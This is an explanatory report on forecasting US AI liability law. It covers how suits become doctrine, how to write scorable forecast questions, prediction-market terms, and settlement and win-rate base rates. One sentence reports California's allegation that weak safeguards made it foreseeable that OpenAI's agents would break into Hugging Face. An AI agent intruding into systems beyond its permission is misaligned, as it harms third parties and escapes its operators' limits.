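# Forecasting AI Liability Law from Settlements, Early Rulings and Litigation Base Rates

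## From lawsuit to legal rule

AI liability law determines when the developer of an AI system must pay for harm the system helped to cause, or for copying other people's work to build it. It covers injury, defamation and copyright claims, and most of the cases so far are in the United States. The rules are unsettled. Few of the main questions have gone beyond a trial judge, some of the best-known cases have ended in settlements, and new suits keep arriving. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs brought complaints against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in a single week of October 2026.

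Forecasting AI liability law means estimating the probability that courts will adopt a particular rule. An insurer pricing a policy for a chatbot company makes such a forecast, at least implicitly. Lawyers call the rules that courts apply across cases "doctrine", as distinct from who won one case or what a defendant paid to end it. A lawsuit can run for years and get wide press coverage without producing any doctrine. The easiest way to see why is to follow one from the start.

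In an invented case, a man in Ohio asks a chatbot whether he can safely take two medicines together, and it answers yes. He takes them, his kidneys fail, and he sues the chatbot's maker, a company in California.

### From complaint to verdict

The case begins when he files a complaint, a document that gives his account of what happened, why the law entitles him to something, and what he wants. He alleges that the chatbot was a defective product, that the company released it carelessly, and that nobody warned him. He could file in an Ohio state court. He could also file in a federal court, because federal courts hear disputes between residents of different states when more than $75,000 is at stake, according to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website. Filing the complaint doesn't decide the dispute or bind anyone.

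The company usually responds first with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case at the start because the complaint states no valid claim. The judge assumes the man's story is true and decides only whether the law would then offer him anything. If the judge grants the motion in full, the man has lost, though judges often let a plaintiff rewrite the complaint and try again. If the judge denies it, the man can look for evidence, but neither side has won. The best-known chatbot ruling to date, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), is a partial denial. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) points out that such a ruling does not establish that the alleged facts are true or that the claims will succeed later.

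The claims that survive go on to discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lawsuits Against the Federal Government*. The man's lawyers ask for the company's internal tests of medical questions. The company asks for his full chat history and his medical records. Witnesses answer questions under oath in depositions. Discovery produces no legal rule, but it changes what each side thinks the case is worth. Much of it stays out of public view, since reporters have no right to attend the depositions.

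Either side may then ask for summary judgment, which a judge grants without a trial when the evidence leaves no material fact in dispute. Suppose both sides agree that the chatbot's reply ended with advice to ask a pharmacist. The judge might hold that this was an adequate warning as a matter of law, which would end the warning claim and leave the others for trial. Such a ruling is still one judge's view, but it is better evidence about doctrine than a refusal to dismiss because the judge has applied the law to facts that the parties have tested.

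As U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* describes, the judge at trial explains the law, and the jury decides whether the company is responsible and what it must pay, based on whether the claim is more likely true than not. Any statement of the legal rule therefore comes from the judge's instructions, which jurors apply to the facts, ordinarily without giving reasons. If they award the man $4 million, an outsider cannot tell from the figure alone whether they blamed the design or the missing warning. Another jury could hear the same evidence and find for the company without either jury making a legal mistake. A verdict binds the parties to that case, though some courts will also hold a defendant in later cases to a factual finding it has already lost on.

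A jury verdict does not set legal precedent, a point that gets lost in public discussion of the social media trials that many people treat as a preview for AI. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million against Meta and Google over the addictive design of their platforms, and a New Mexico case against Meta ended in a $375 million penalty. *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Frances, Pierre and Simpson, 2026) says that the verdicts may help set a precedent for AI cases, and that juries may not accept the defence that federal law makes platforms immune. But whether an immunity applies is a question of law for judges. The two verdicts are good evidence of what jurors will punish and how heavily, which affects settlement amounts.

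### Whom a ruling binds

The losing side can appeal. In the federal system, a panel of three judges reviews the case. This is the first stage at which a ruling can bind courts in other cases.

A ruling is binding on a later court that must follow it, and persuasive for a court that may choose whether to follow it. A court must follow the courts that can reverse it. Trial judges do not review other trial courts, so a first-instance ruling, meaning a decision by a trial court, binds no other court. In a footnote to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Camreta v. Greene* (2011), Justice Elena Kagan quoted a standard treatise for the rule that a federal trial judge's decision is not binding on other judges in the same district, or "even upon the same judge in a different case". If the man from Ohio wins a ruling that a chatbot is a product, the judge in the next courtroom can still decide the opposite.

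A federal appeals court's rulings bind the trial judges in its region. Twelve regional courts of appeals sit above the ninety-four federal trial districts. Ohio is in the Sixth Circuit with Kentucky, Michigan and Tennessee, so federal trial judges in those four states must follow the Sixth Circuit's decisions, but judges in California do not have to. Only Supreme Court rulings bind courts across the whole country, and only on questions of federal law.

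A court decision may bind fewer later cases than the headline about it suggests. Schafer (2013), in *Federal Law, Federal Courts, and Binding and Persuasive Authority*, a guide for law students, gives three reasons. First, most appeals courts designate some of their opinions "unpublished", and those are only persuasive. Second, only the holding binds, meaning the decision and the reasoning it needed. Later courts may disregard any other remarks, which are called dicta. For example, the Supreme Court wrote in a 1974 defamation case that there is no such thing as a false idea. Lawyers treated that sentence as a general protection for opinions, but in 1990 the Court said it had never meant to create one. Third, a later court can distinguish the precedent by showing that the facts differ in a way that matters.

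For AI, the most important way around a precedent is to distinguish it, which means showing that the earlier case differs in a way that matters legally. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit issued the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The case concerned a legal search engine that returned passages from existing court opinions and generated no text of its own. A chatbot company will argue that this difference is material.

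### State law in a federal courtroom

Injury claims are more complicated because they fall mostly under state law. In *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* (1938), the Supreme Court held that a federal court hearing such a claim must apply state law, whether made by the state's legislature or its highest court. The rule is meant to ensure that the same law governs the Ohio man's claim in state and federal court. *Certification Comes of Age* (2025), a law review article, traces what followed the decision.

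If the Ohio Supreme Court has never considered a case about a chatbot, the federal judge has to predict how that court would rule today, based on its older decisions on related issues. *Predicated Predictions* (Clerkin, 2021) describes how federal judges occasionally predict that a state's highest court would depart from one of its own earlier decisions. Federal trial judges in Ohio follow the Sixth Circuit's predictions, but Ohio state courts don't have to, and the Ohio Supreme Court can reject a prediction the following year.

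A federal court that is unsure of state law can certify the question, which means asking the state's highest court for the answer instead of guessing. The US Supreme Court first suggested this in 1960. One such answer on whether a chatbot is a product could shape that state's law more than a dozen federal rulings.

State and federal courts in California are already hearing similar claims against OpenAI. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a state court in San Francisco consolidated twelve suits alleging psychological harm from ChatGPT. Two months later, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in the same city, declined to pause a federal suit over the suicide of a man who had killed his mother, although a state case over the mother's death was already under way. Both suits make strict liability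 and negligence claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The two trial courts could decide the same point of California law differently, and neither decision would bind the other court.

### Settlement, and three things to forecast

The man and the company can settle at any stage, even while the jury deliberates. U.S. Courts notes that the overwhelming majority of civil cases end before trial, through a judge's order or a settlement, and that the terms often stay private. A settlement is a contract that ends the dispute between the people who signed it and creates no legal rule. *Garcia* settled in January 2026, on largely undisclosed terms, before any appeals court had reviewed the trial judge's ruling.

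Settling does not usually undo rulings a court has already made. The U.S. Supreme Court has held that a losing party who settles ordinarily gives up the claim to have the adverse decision erased. A company that fears an unfavorable appeals ruling therefore has reason to settle before the court decides.

Forecasts about litigation tend to conflate the legal rule, the result of a case, and the money paid. *Camreta* shows how much these can differ. In 2003 a child protection worker and a deputy sheriff in Oregon interviewed a nine-year-old girl at her school, without a warrant, about suspected abuse. Her mother sued. The federal appeals court held that the interview violated the Constitution, but that the officials owed nothing because no earlier decision had made the violation clear. They had won, but any official in that court's territory who did the same again could now be liable, and Oregon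 revised its legal advice to caseworkers. They cared enough about the rule to appeal anyway. In 2011 the Supreme Court agreed that they could, then found that the dispute was over because the girl had grown up and moved across the country, and vacated the constitutional ruling. That removed the rule, but the officials had still won and still owed nothing.

Someone who had correctly predicted who would pay whom in that case would still have missed the rule twice. The same could happen in the Ohio case. The Sixth Circuit might revive the man's suit after a dismissal by holding that a chatbot is a product, and a jury might then find that his kidneys failed for some other reason. The company would pay nothing, but the holding would leave every chatbot maker doing business in Ohio worse off.

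### The open questions

Most of the argument over AI liability concerns six questions of legal doctrine. Federal law governs the questions about speech, immunity and copyright, so the Supreme Court could eventually settle them nationwide. State law governs most of the rest, though the First Amendment limits defamation claims, and the answers can differ from state to state.

- Is a chatbot a product, so that an injured user can sue over a defect without having to prove carelessness? Google argued in a California case that a chatbot's changing outputs do not suit such claims, as Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported.
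- Does the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech, protect what a chatbot produces? The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University argues that it cannot shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.
- Does Section 230, the 1996 statute that protects online services from liability for what their users post, cover text that a company's own model composes? Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, wrote that courts had rejected the defence for chatbots, but trial-court rulings to that effect would bind no other court.
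- Must a chatbot maker act to prevent a user's suicide or a user's crime against someone else, and when did the chatbot cause the death? OpenAI's position in the Florida case is that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* has the filing), while in suicide and psychosis cases Frances and colleagues expect companies to argue that heavy chatbot use was a symptom of the illness.
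- When is a company liable for defamation if its chatbot invents a damaging fact about a real person? In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue such a claim against Google under ordinary defamation precedents and left the novel issues for later, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) recounts.
- Is it fair use, the copyright exception for certain unlicensed copying, to train a generative model on protected works? Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, writing for a group that represents copyright owners, thinks the Third Circuit's reasoning bodes ill for the developers, but that court had no generative system before it.

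## Writing a forecast question that can be scored

The question "Will AI companies be liable for what their chatbots do?" can't be scored, because some companies will pay for some harms in some states and others won't. Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasting, tests a question by asking whether a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event happened. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, published by the large forecasting site Metaculus, adopts this test and advises users whose question fails it to ask several narrower ones.

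A forecast question can be scored only if it has a definite answer. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The resolution criteria are the written terms that decide whether the outcome counts as 1 or 0. Even careful writers get them wrong. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) estimate that Metaculus has had to annul about 8% of its questions.

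### From a topic to an event

A forecast question needs to specify the legal rule at issue and the state whose law applies. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In the related suit where OpenAI denies any duty to warn, a judge who agrees may never decide whether ChatGPT is a product. "Will OpenAI win the Florida cases?" could therefore resolve cleanly without helping an insurer understand product liability.

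The question also needs to specify which courts count. The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 filed separately, but Bernard and Hendrix found that they shared lawyers and that the complaints contain large identical passages. Up to eight judges may therefore rule on much the same argument. If each had a 20% chance of accepting it and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would accept it would be 83%. Judges would influence each other, so the true figure would be lower, but the answer to a question that any court can satisfy would still depend mostly on how many people have sued. Counting only appellate courts removes most of that effect.

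A question's deadline matters more than it seems to. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution had announced a plan, questions asking whether it would act within three months almost always resolved No. Appeals are slow too, so if the deadline is short, everyone can answer No and be right. But forecasters must wait years for feedback if the deadline is distant. The writer should also say whether a ruling must still stand at the deadline, since a higher court can vacate one, as the Supreme Court did in *Camreta*. Even the time zone can matter. A ruling released in San Francisco at 5 p.m. on December 31 falls on January 1 in UTC, the default on Metaculus.

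The writer then has to decide which rulings count. Requiring a holding excludes passing remarks and refusals to dismiss, which a headline may present as rulings that chatbots are products. But lawyers argue about what counts as a holding, and a dispute over one word can affect large sums of money. *It's Not on the House*, a note from the law firm Steptoe, describes a case in which traders bet about $57 million on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" at the 2026 Super Bowl. She danced briefly in the background without a microphone. The exchange Polymarket decided that she had performed. Its competitor Kalshi called the case ambiguous and paid both sides at the last traded price, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No.

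One remedy is to name a referee in advance, which is easier than agreeing on one after a dispute begins. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured animal products. By late 2021 it was unclear what "regularly sell" and "restaurant" meant, and the two sides had to bring in an arbiter.

Last, the writer has to cover the ways a dispute can end without any ruling on the point:

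- **Settlement.** A settlement should not count as an answer to a question about the rule, though it may count in a question about money.
- **Bankruptcy.** A bankruptcy filing in the United States automatically pauses most suits against the company that files. A question tied to one defendant could then sit unresolved past its deadline, unless its terms provide for this.
- **Legislation.** Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, argues that Florida's suit against OpenAI may show lawmakers which chatbot problems to legislate against, whether the state wins or loses. If a legislature declares chatbots to be products, judges may never answer the question under the older law. An insurer would care about the statute as much as about a ruling, while someone forecasting judges would not, so the right treatment depends on who is asking.

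### The contract on Musk's suit

Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts on future events, offered a contract on Elon Musk's suit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. A Yes contract paid $1 if Musk won. Customers of the brokerage Robinhood could buy the contract on a page titled *Will Elon win his case against OpenAI?*, which described the event as the federal court siding with Musk before 2027. The page linked to the full terms but did not mention settlement.

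The 7 Oracles, a newsletter that recommended buying Yes during the trial, read the market's resolution rules. It told readers that any publicly disclosed settlement before a verdict would count as a win for Musk, and gave the example of OpenAI's charity receiving $50 million.

The rules support only part of this. *CASEWIN* is Kalshi's template for contracts on court cases, with blanks for the names. It almost certainly governed the Musk contract, because its list of approved sources matches the one in another listing of the contract, Solflare's *Will Elon win his case against OpenAI?*, and the newsletter quotes its phrase "superior outcome". Under the template, a settlement is a win for the named party if it includes a disclosed net payment to that party, but not if the money goes the other way. If the terms are sealed and no approved source reports the direction of payment within seven days,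 neither side wins and Yes pays nothing.

So a settlement could count as a victory in court, but disclosure alone was not enough, because the money had to go to Musk. Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, had already told the court in April that he would seek no remedy for his personal benefit and wanted the disputed gains returned to the OpenAI charity. In the newsletter's example, the $50 million goes to that charity, which is part of the organization he was suing. A strict reader of the rules would see no payment to Musk, though a generous one would see him getting some of what he had asked for. A settlement that gave Musk $1 million personally and left OpenAI unchanged would have been far worse for him, but it would have resolved Yes without much argument.

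A win for Musk at trial could also have been hard to score. The template's first test is which side receives more money, and Musk would have received none. The second test is who prevailed on the claims seeking the most money in the original pleadings, which he filed before narrowing his demands. He would probably have passed the second test, but a contract about who won a trial should not need that much interpretation.

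Polymarket's terms, which Accrue's *Will Elon Musk win his case against Sam Altman?* reproduces, have nearly the same settlement clause, but Kalshi's own contract on an earlier Musk suit did not. Under Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification* (2024), Yes paid only if the court granted a judgment Musk had requested, and a settlement ended trading. The two Kalshi titles are almost identical, so anyone comparing the prices might not have noticed that the contracts covered different events.

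Fees and risk aside, the price of a $1 contract is roughly the market's probability that it will pay. For Kalshi's 2026 contract, that was the chance of a judgment for Musk plus the chance of a settlement with a disclosed payment to him. Manifold, a site that uses play money, listed judgments and settlement as separate outcomes. At one point in the trial, its market *Outcome of Musk v OpenAI?* gave a full defense win 39%, the two kinds of Musk win 32% together, and settlement 24%. On those numbers, the Kalshi contract could have been worth anywhere from 32 cents, if no settlement would involve a disclosed payment to Musk, to 56 cents, if every settlement would.

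Even a perfectly drafted contract on Musk's suit against OpenAI would have provided little evidence about AI liability. The dispute was about a charity's promises, the contract's rules excluded appeals, and the case ended at trial because of a missed filing deadline, without a ruling on the merits, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported.

### Rewriting a vague question

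Take a question an insurer might ask:

> Will AI companies be liable when a chatbot injures someone?

The first step is to replace the word "liable" with a single proposition that a court can accept or reject. "Liable" can refer to the legal rule, the outcome of a case or the money paid.

> Will a court hold that a chatbot is a product under strict product liability law?

This is better, but a ruling by one trial judge anywhere could make it resolve Yes, and without an end date it could never resolve No. The second step adds the court, the kind of ruling and the dates.

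> Between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2028, will a federal or state appellate court hold, in a published opinion, that a generative AI chatbot is a product under any US state's strict product liability law?

Requiring a published appellate opinion limits the question to rulings that generally bind some other court. It also makes it possible to check a No, because these opinions are public and one on this subject would be reported the same day. Bosse and colleagues found that some of the hardest questions to resolve were those where someone had to confirm that an obscure event had not happened.

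The third step is the fine print, which deals with the endings a careful writer can foresee.

- A court "holds" something if it decides the point and needs it to reach its result. Saying that a complaint plausibly alleges a product is not enough.
- A holding that the app's design is a product, but the words it produces are not, counts as Yes.
- If one suit settles, or its defendant goes bankrupt, the question stays open, because another suit may produce the ruling.
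- A statute does not count, and neither does an opinion that merely applies a statute declaring chatbots to be products.
- The first qualifying opinion decides the question, unless a higher court has vacated it by the deadline.
- If people disagree about whether an opinion qualifies, three lawyers named in advance decide by majority.

Under Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, moderators check that the headline does not make a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria. The rule about app design makes the headline fail this check, because a reader would take "a chatbot is a product" to include what the chatbot says. The headline should therefore read "is, at least in part, a product".

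### Whether a court decides, and which way

The rewritten question still has a serious defect. It resolves No if an appellate court holds that a chatbot is not a product, which would be a major victory for a chatbot company. It also resolves No if no appellate court reaches the issue by the end of 2028, which would leave the issue undecided.

Suppose two forecasters both answer 15%. Ana thinks there is a 20% chance that a court will decide in time, and a 75% chance that it will say yes if it does. Ben thinks there is a 90% chance that a court will decide in time, but only about a 17% chance that it will say yes if it does. Ana expects the companies to lose if a court ever decides, while Ben expects them to win soon. If the deadline passes without a decision, both get an excellent score of 0.0225, even though Ben was badly wrong about the timing.

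The solution is to ask two questions.

> Between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2028, will a federal or state appellate court decide, in a published opinion, whether a generative AI chatbot is a product under any US state's strict product liability law?

> If so, will the first such opinion hold that it is, at least in part?

Ana and Ben now give different answers to the first question. If no court decides, Ana scores 0.04 and Ben scores 0.81. The second question goes unscored, which is fair because nothing has tested their views of the law. Metaculus calls this format a conditional pair and annuls the "if" question when its condition fails. The detailed resolution rules still apply, and a settlement now affects only the score on the first question.

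The split also separates two kinds of evidence. To estimate whether a court will decide, a forecaster needs to know how many suits are pending, how fast appeals move and how often defendants settle. The direction of a ruling depends more on older precedents and what judges have written so far. One experiment modestly supports working in parts. Bosse and colleagues had an AI system break each of 500 forecasting questions into three to five smaller ones, research those, and then answer the original. The average Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The margins of error overlap, and few of the questions were about courts, but the version with smaller questions scored better in 94% of the researchers' statistical resamples.

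But the second question may go unscored for years, so a forecaster who wants to learn from experience has to ask many such questions about different rules. Because the question is conditional, Ana's 75% applies only to a case in which neither side settled before an appellate court could rule. Such a case may differ from the ordinary dispute between an injured user and a chatbot company.

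## Building base rates from court records

Forecasts like Ana's 75% and Ben's 17% usually start from a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a defined set of comparable past cases. Forecasters call that set the reference class. American courts keep records on millions of civil suits, so a base rate is rarely hard to find, but two careful people can look at the same suits and get 2% and 59%.

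### What to divide by

Theodore Eisenberg, a law professor, tracked the outcomes of 1,672 federal job-discrimination suits from 1988 to 2003. Judges dismissed 317 of them, and 833 settled early. Of the remaining 522, employers won 293 on summary judgment and another 129 cases settled late, which left 100 for trial. Employees won 32 of the trials.

So how often do employees win? It depends on which suits go in the denominator, and on whether a settlement is a win.

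| Cases counted | Employee wins | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 32 | 100 | 32% |
| All cases a court decided | 32 | 710 | 4.5% |
| All filings | 32 | 1,672 | 1.9% |
| All filings, with settlements as wins | 994 | 1,672 | 59% |

The 32% is useful to a lawyer about to go to trial. The 59% is useful to an insurer who wants to know how often a suit costs the employer money, although it counts token and huge payments alike. The 4.5% is the closest to what most people mean by a win rate in court.

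None of these figures is quite what a forecaster of doctrine needs. An employee who defeats a motion for summary judgment may have won an important legal argument, but if she then settles or loses at trial, she isn't counted among the 32 winners. The reference class for Ana's 75% would be appellate opinions that decided whether some new kind of thing, such as software or electricity, counts as a product, and the base rate would be the share in which the court said yes. Court clerks don't record this, so somebody has to read the opinions. For the other question, whether an appellate court will decide the point by the end of 2028, the base rate would be the share of suits filed that led to a published appellate opinion on the point within a similar time.

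### How many cases settle

About 0.7% of federal civil cases reach trial, but the rest don't all settle. A case can also end when a judge dismisses it, one side wins summary judgment, the defendant never shows up, or the plaintiff gives up. People often overestimate the settlement rate by counting all of these as settlements. In Eisenberg's data, 94% of the suits ended without a trial but only 58% settled.

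Eisenberg and Lanvers (2009), in *What is the Settlement Rate and Why Should We Care?*, examined about 3,300 cases from two federal districts, one in Pennsylvania and one in Georgia, and found that about two-thirds settled. They also found that the rate depends on the purpose of measuring it, since a researcher who treats settlement as a sign that plaintiffs got something will count cases differently from one measuring how many disputes end without a judge's decision.

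Settlement rates also vary by location. Injury claims and other torts settled 63.8% of the time in one of the two districts and 87.2% in the other, according to WorkCompCentral, a trade publication. It was reporting on a later study, which found that 84% of cases settled, 13% were abandoned, and fewer than 2% went to trial or otherwise reached a decision. The later study's analysts thought that Eisenberg and Lanvers had overstated settlement rates by not separating abandoned cases from settled ones.

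A court file may show only that the plaintiff withdrew the suit, not whether the defendant privately paid a large sum, a small one or nothing. In *Settlement as Construct*, Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker (2024) define settlement as any resolution by the parties themselves, and they used machine learning to count such endings in federal court records. This approach is reasonable, but their settlement rate doesn't measure how often plaintiffs were paid.

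Forecasters of AI liability should start from a settlement rate of roughly two-thirds instead of 99%, and expect it to vary by type of claim. Of every hundred chatbot suits, a two-thirds rate would leave about thirty-three that could produce a ruling, while a 99% rate would leave one. Many of those thirty-three will end without deciding anything new.

### How a base rate goes out of date

Plaintiffs won almost 70% of the civil cases that federal trial courts decided in the third quarter of 1985, but about 30% of those decided in 2017. Lahav and Siegelman (2019), in *The Curious Incident of the Falling Win Rate*, found the drop in the federal courts' data on closed cases. They counted every case that ended in a court decision, at any stage. Few of these cases went to trial, and roughly half closed before the defendant had filed a response.

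Most of the fall in plaintiffs' win rate came between 1985 and 1995, and about 60% of it came from a change in the kinds of cases courts were deciding. In 1985, more than a quarter of all decisions were in suits over overpaid veterans' benefits, which the federal government brought and nearly always won. By 1994 these suits had almost disappeared, after Congress moved veterans' appeals to a new tribunal. Meanwhile, courts decided more prisoner petitions, which almost always fail.

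To measure the rest of the fall, Lahav and Siegelman built an index, similar to a price index, that holds the mix of cases roughly steady and tracks how often plaintiffs win within each type of lawsuit. The index fell by about a fifth, or 14 percentage points from a starting rate of 70%. Of the 28 largest categories in 1985, only three had a higher win rate in 2016. Plaintiffs in copyright, medical malpractice and car accident cases all won less often.

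Lahav and Siegelman could not explain those 14 points. They considered several possibilities:

- **Weaker suits.** Plaintiffs might have filed worse cases, but total filings were falling, and lawyers who are paid only when they win should have become choosier well within ten years.
- **Tougher defendants.** If defendants had begun fighting cases they used to settle, courts would have decided a larger share of cases. The share fell steadily.
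- **More selective settlement.** Defendants might have become better at spotting and settling the cases they would lose. But the share of cases that courts decided fell more or less steadily from 1980 to 2016, while the win rate dropped sharply only between 1985 and 1995.
- **Less sympathetic judges.** The share of judges appointed by Democratic presidents fell and recovered at roughly the right times. But win rates also fell in fields where most plaintiffs are businesses, and the public data omit the judges' names.
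- **More individuals suing institutions.** This has some support. People suing over Social Security benefits won 63% of decided cases in 1984 and about 10% in 1996. But the data don't distinguish individuals from organizations, and commercial plaintiffs lost ground too.

A forecaster in 1985 who applied the 70% rate to an injury claim would have been using a number heavily influenced by government debt collection cases. A better reference class would match the type of claim, the kind of plaintiff and the stage of the case, and would use data from several periods to see whether the rate was changing. Each restriction leaves fewer cases, though. For AI liability, the closest match is the AI docket itself, which has many filings but very few decisions.

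### The AI docket in early December 2026

Copyright suits are the easiest to count. The website Chat GPT Is Eating the World maps them, and its *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026) showed 139 US suits as of August 31. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports at least eight more in November.

Few of these suits have ended. Late in 2025, when the total was 61, Chat GPT Is Eating the World listed three voluntary dismissals and three cases on appeal. The technology company had filed one of the dismissed suits, *Brave Software v. News Corp.*, so the plaintiff isn't always the copyright owner. The August 2026 map shows a class settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by authors against the maker of Claude, and partial settlements in the record companies' suits against two makers of music generators, Suno and Uncharted Labs. The Third Circuit's ruling in *Thomson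 Reuters* didn't end that case, because the trial judge had sent it two questions before final judgment, at the parties' request.

Injury suits are harder to count because many are in state courts, which keep separate records. Bernard and Hendrix reported that Tech Justice Law, a litigation group that helped bring the first suits against Character.AI, had joined in a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California state courts before it added four on October 14, 2026. One of the four concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide, and two others allege psychosis. Tech Justice Law (2026) expects these three to join the proceeding in San Francisco that already combines similar cases. *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (Love, 2026) describes a suit that a North Carolina family filed against Google in a California state court in November, over months of conversations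 about suicide between their 13-year-old daughter and Gemini, Google's AI model, on a school laptop. The best-known outcome of an injury suit is still the settlement of *Garcia*.

At least ten states have sued OpenAI, all since June 2026. Florida sued first, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports that California sued on November 16, alleging that inadequate safeguards made it foreseeable that OpenAI's agents would break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On November 12, nonprofits including Public Citizen asked a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models at five companies, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit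 Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

Pooling all of these as "AI liability suits" would be a mistake because they make different legal claims. The eight October suits mainly allege deception, based on OpenAI's allegedly unfounded claims about safety. Montana adds a privacy claim, and Iowa adds a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices. OpenAI could lose all of these cases without any court deciding whether a chatbot is a product. The filings relevant to that question are mostly the private injury suits.

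### Pending cases

In August 2025, *Master list of lawsuits v. AI* (2024), which is still being updated, included 47 US copyright suits. Three had ended, all by voluntary dismissal. Within weeks, Anthropic agreed to settle *Bartz*, so a base rate taken from those three endings would have wrongly suggested that copyright owners always give up.

Statisticians call a pending case censored because its outcome was unknown when they counted it. Many AI cases are censored. The website's *Updated Map of US copyright suits v. AI (Oct. 24, 2025)* listed 56 suits, so about 83 of the 139 on the August 2026 map, or 60%, were no more than ten months old. Hardly any of those suits have had time to reach a ruling on the merits.

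Leaving out pending cases can bias the win rate, because cases that end early differ from cases that end late. Lahav and Siegelman found that the median plaintiff win took about half as long as the median defendant win. Suppose plaintiffs file 100 suits on the same day, win 40 after one year and lose 60 after two. Someone who counts only the decided cases after eighteen months will find a 100% win rate for plaintiffs, when the true figure is 40%.

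In AI injury suits, an early count of outcomes probably has the opposite bias, making the companies look stronger than they are. Plaintiffs' quick wins in federal court include many cases in which the defendant never responded, but OpenAI and Google do respond. The companies' quickest way to win is a motion to dismiss, while an injured user who refuses to settle needs a trial to win.

The standard remedy is to compare cases of the same age. In a hypothetical docket of 100 suits, 40 are two years old and 60 are one year old. Four of the older suits ended in their first year and nine in their second, and six of the newer ones have ended so far. Although 19 of the 100 suits have ended, 19% understates the chance that a suit ends within two years, because the newer suits have had only one year.

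The right calculation treats each year separately. In the first year, 10 of 100 suits ended, so 90% were still pending. Of the 36 older suits that entered a second year, 27 were still pending at the end of it, or 75%. The share still pending after two years is therefore 90% of 75%, or 67.5%, and the chance of ending within two years is 32.5%. The same method can estimate the chance of a particular kind of ending, such as a published appellate ruling, if the forecaster also tracks the suits that settle or fail before they can produce one.

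### One appellate ruling

There has been one appellate ruling on AI training and fair use, and the copyright owner won. That is some evidence about how often copyright owners will win, but too little to support a base rate of 100%. The usual way to weigh it is to write down what one believed before the ruling and then update that estimate.

The simplest starting belief is a uniform prior, which treats every possible win rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After one win in one case, high rates become more plausible than low ones, because a win is more probable when the true rate is high. The probability that the true rate lies below some value *x* is then *x*². The best estimate of the chance that the copyright owner wins the next case is 2/3, or 67%. The 90% interval runs from 22%, where *x*² is 0.05, to 97%, where *x*² is 0.95.

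The data are compatible with copyright owners losing anywhere from almost none to more than three-quarters of future appeals. After *s* wins in *n* cases, a uniform prior gives an estimated probability of (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2) that the next case is a win.

The uniform prior is doubtful because few copyright lawyers would have thought a 1% win rate as plausible as a 50% one. Suppose an insurer's lawyer believed, from reading older cases, that copyright owners win such disputes about 40% of the time, and held this belief about as firmly as if she had seen ten rulings, four of them for the owner. One more win for the owner would raise her estimate to 5 out of 11, or 45%. Starting from the uniform prior, the same ruling raises the estimate from 50% to 67%.

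Her ten imaginary rulings have to represent a wider reference class, most obviously all US fair-use opinions since the current Copyright Act took effect in 1978. There are hundreds of them, but they concern parodies, biographies, photographs, search engines and much else, so a forecaster has to decide which resemble a case about a language model trained on novels. The Third Circuit called *Thomson Reuters* "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which Ross had hoped to compete directly with the company whose material it used. On that view, the case belongs with others about direct competitors, and it is weaker evidence about chatbots than the 67% suggests.

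Rulings by trial judges would enlarge the sample, but they are awkward to score. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, listed three on AI training at the end of July:

- In *Thomson Reuters*, the trial judge rejected fair use.
- In *Bartz*, the judge held that training a language model was fair use but that building a general library from pirated books was not.
- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge thought that such training would usually not be fair use, but ruled for Meta because the authors' lawyers had failed to develop the evidence.

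With three cases, a single decision about how to code them reverses the result. AI companies lead two to one if each case is coded by who won on training, but copyright owners lead two to one if it is coded by what the judge thought the law generally requires.

### Suits that travel together

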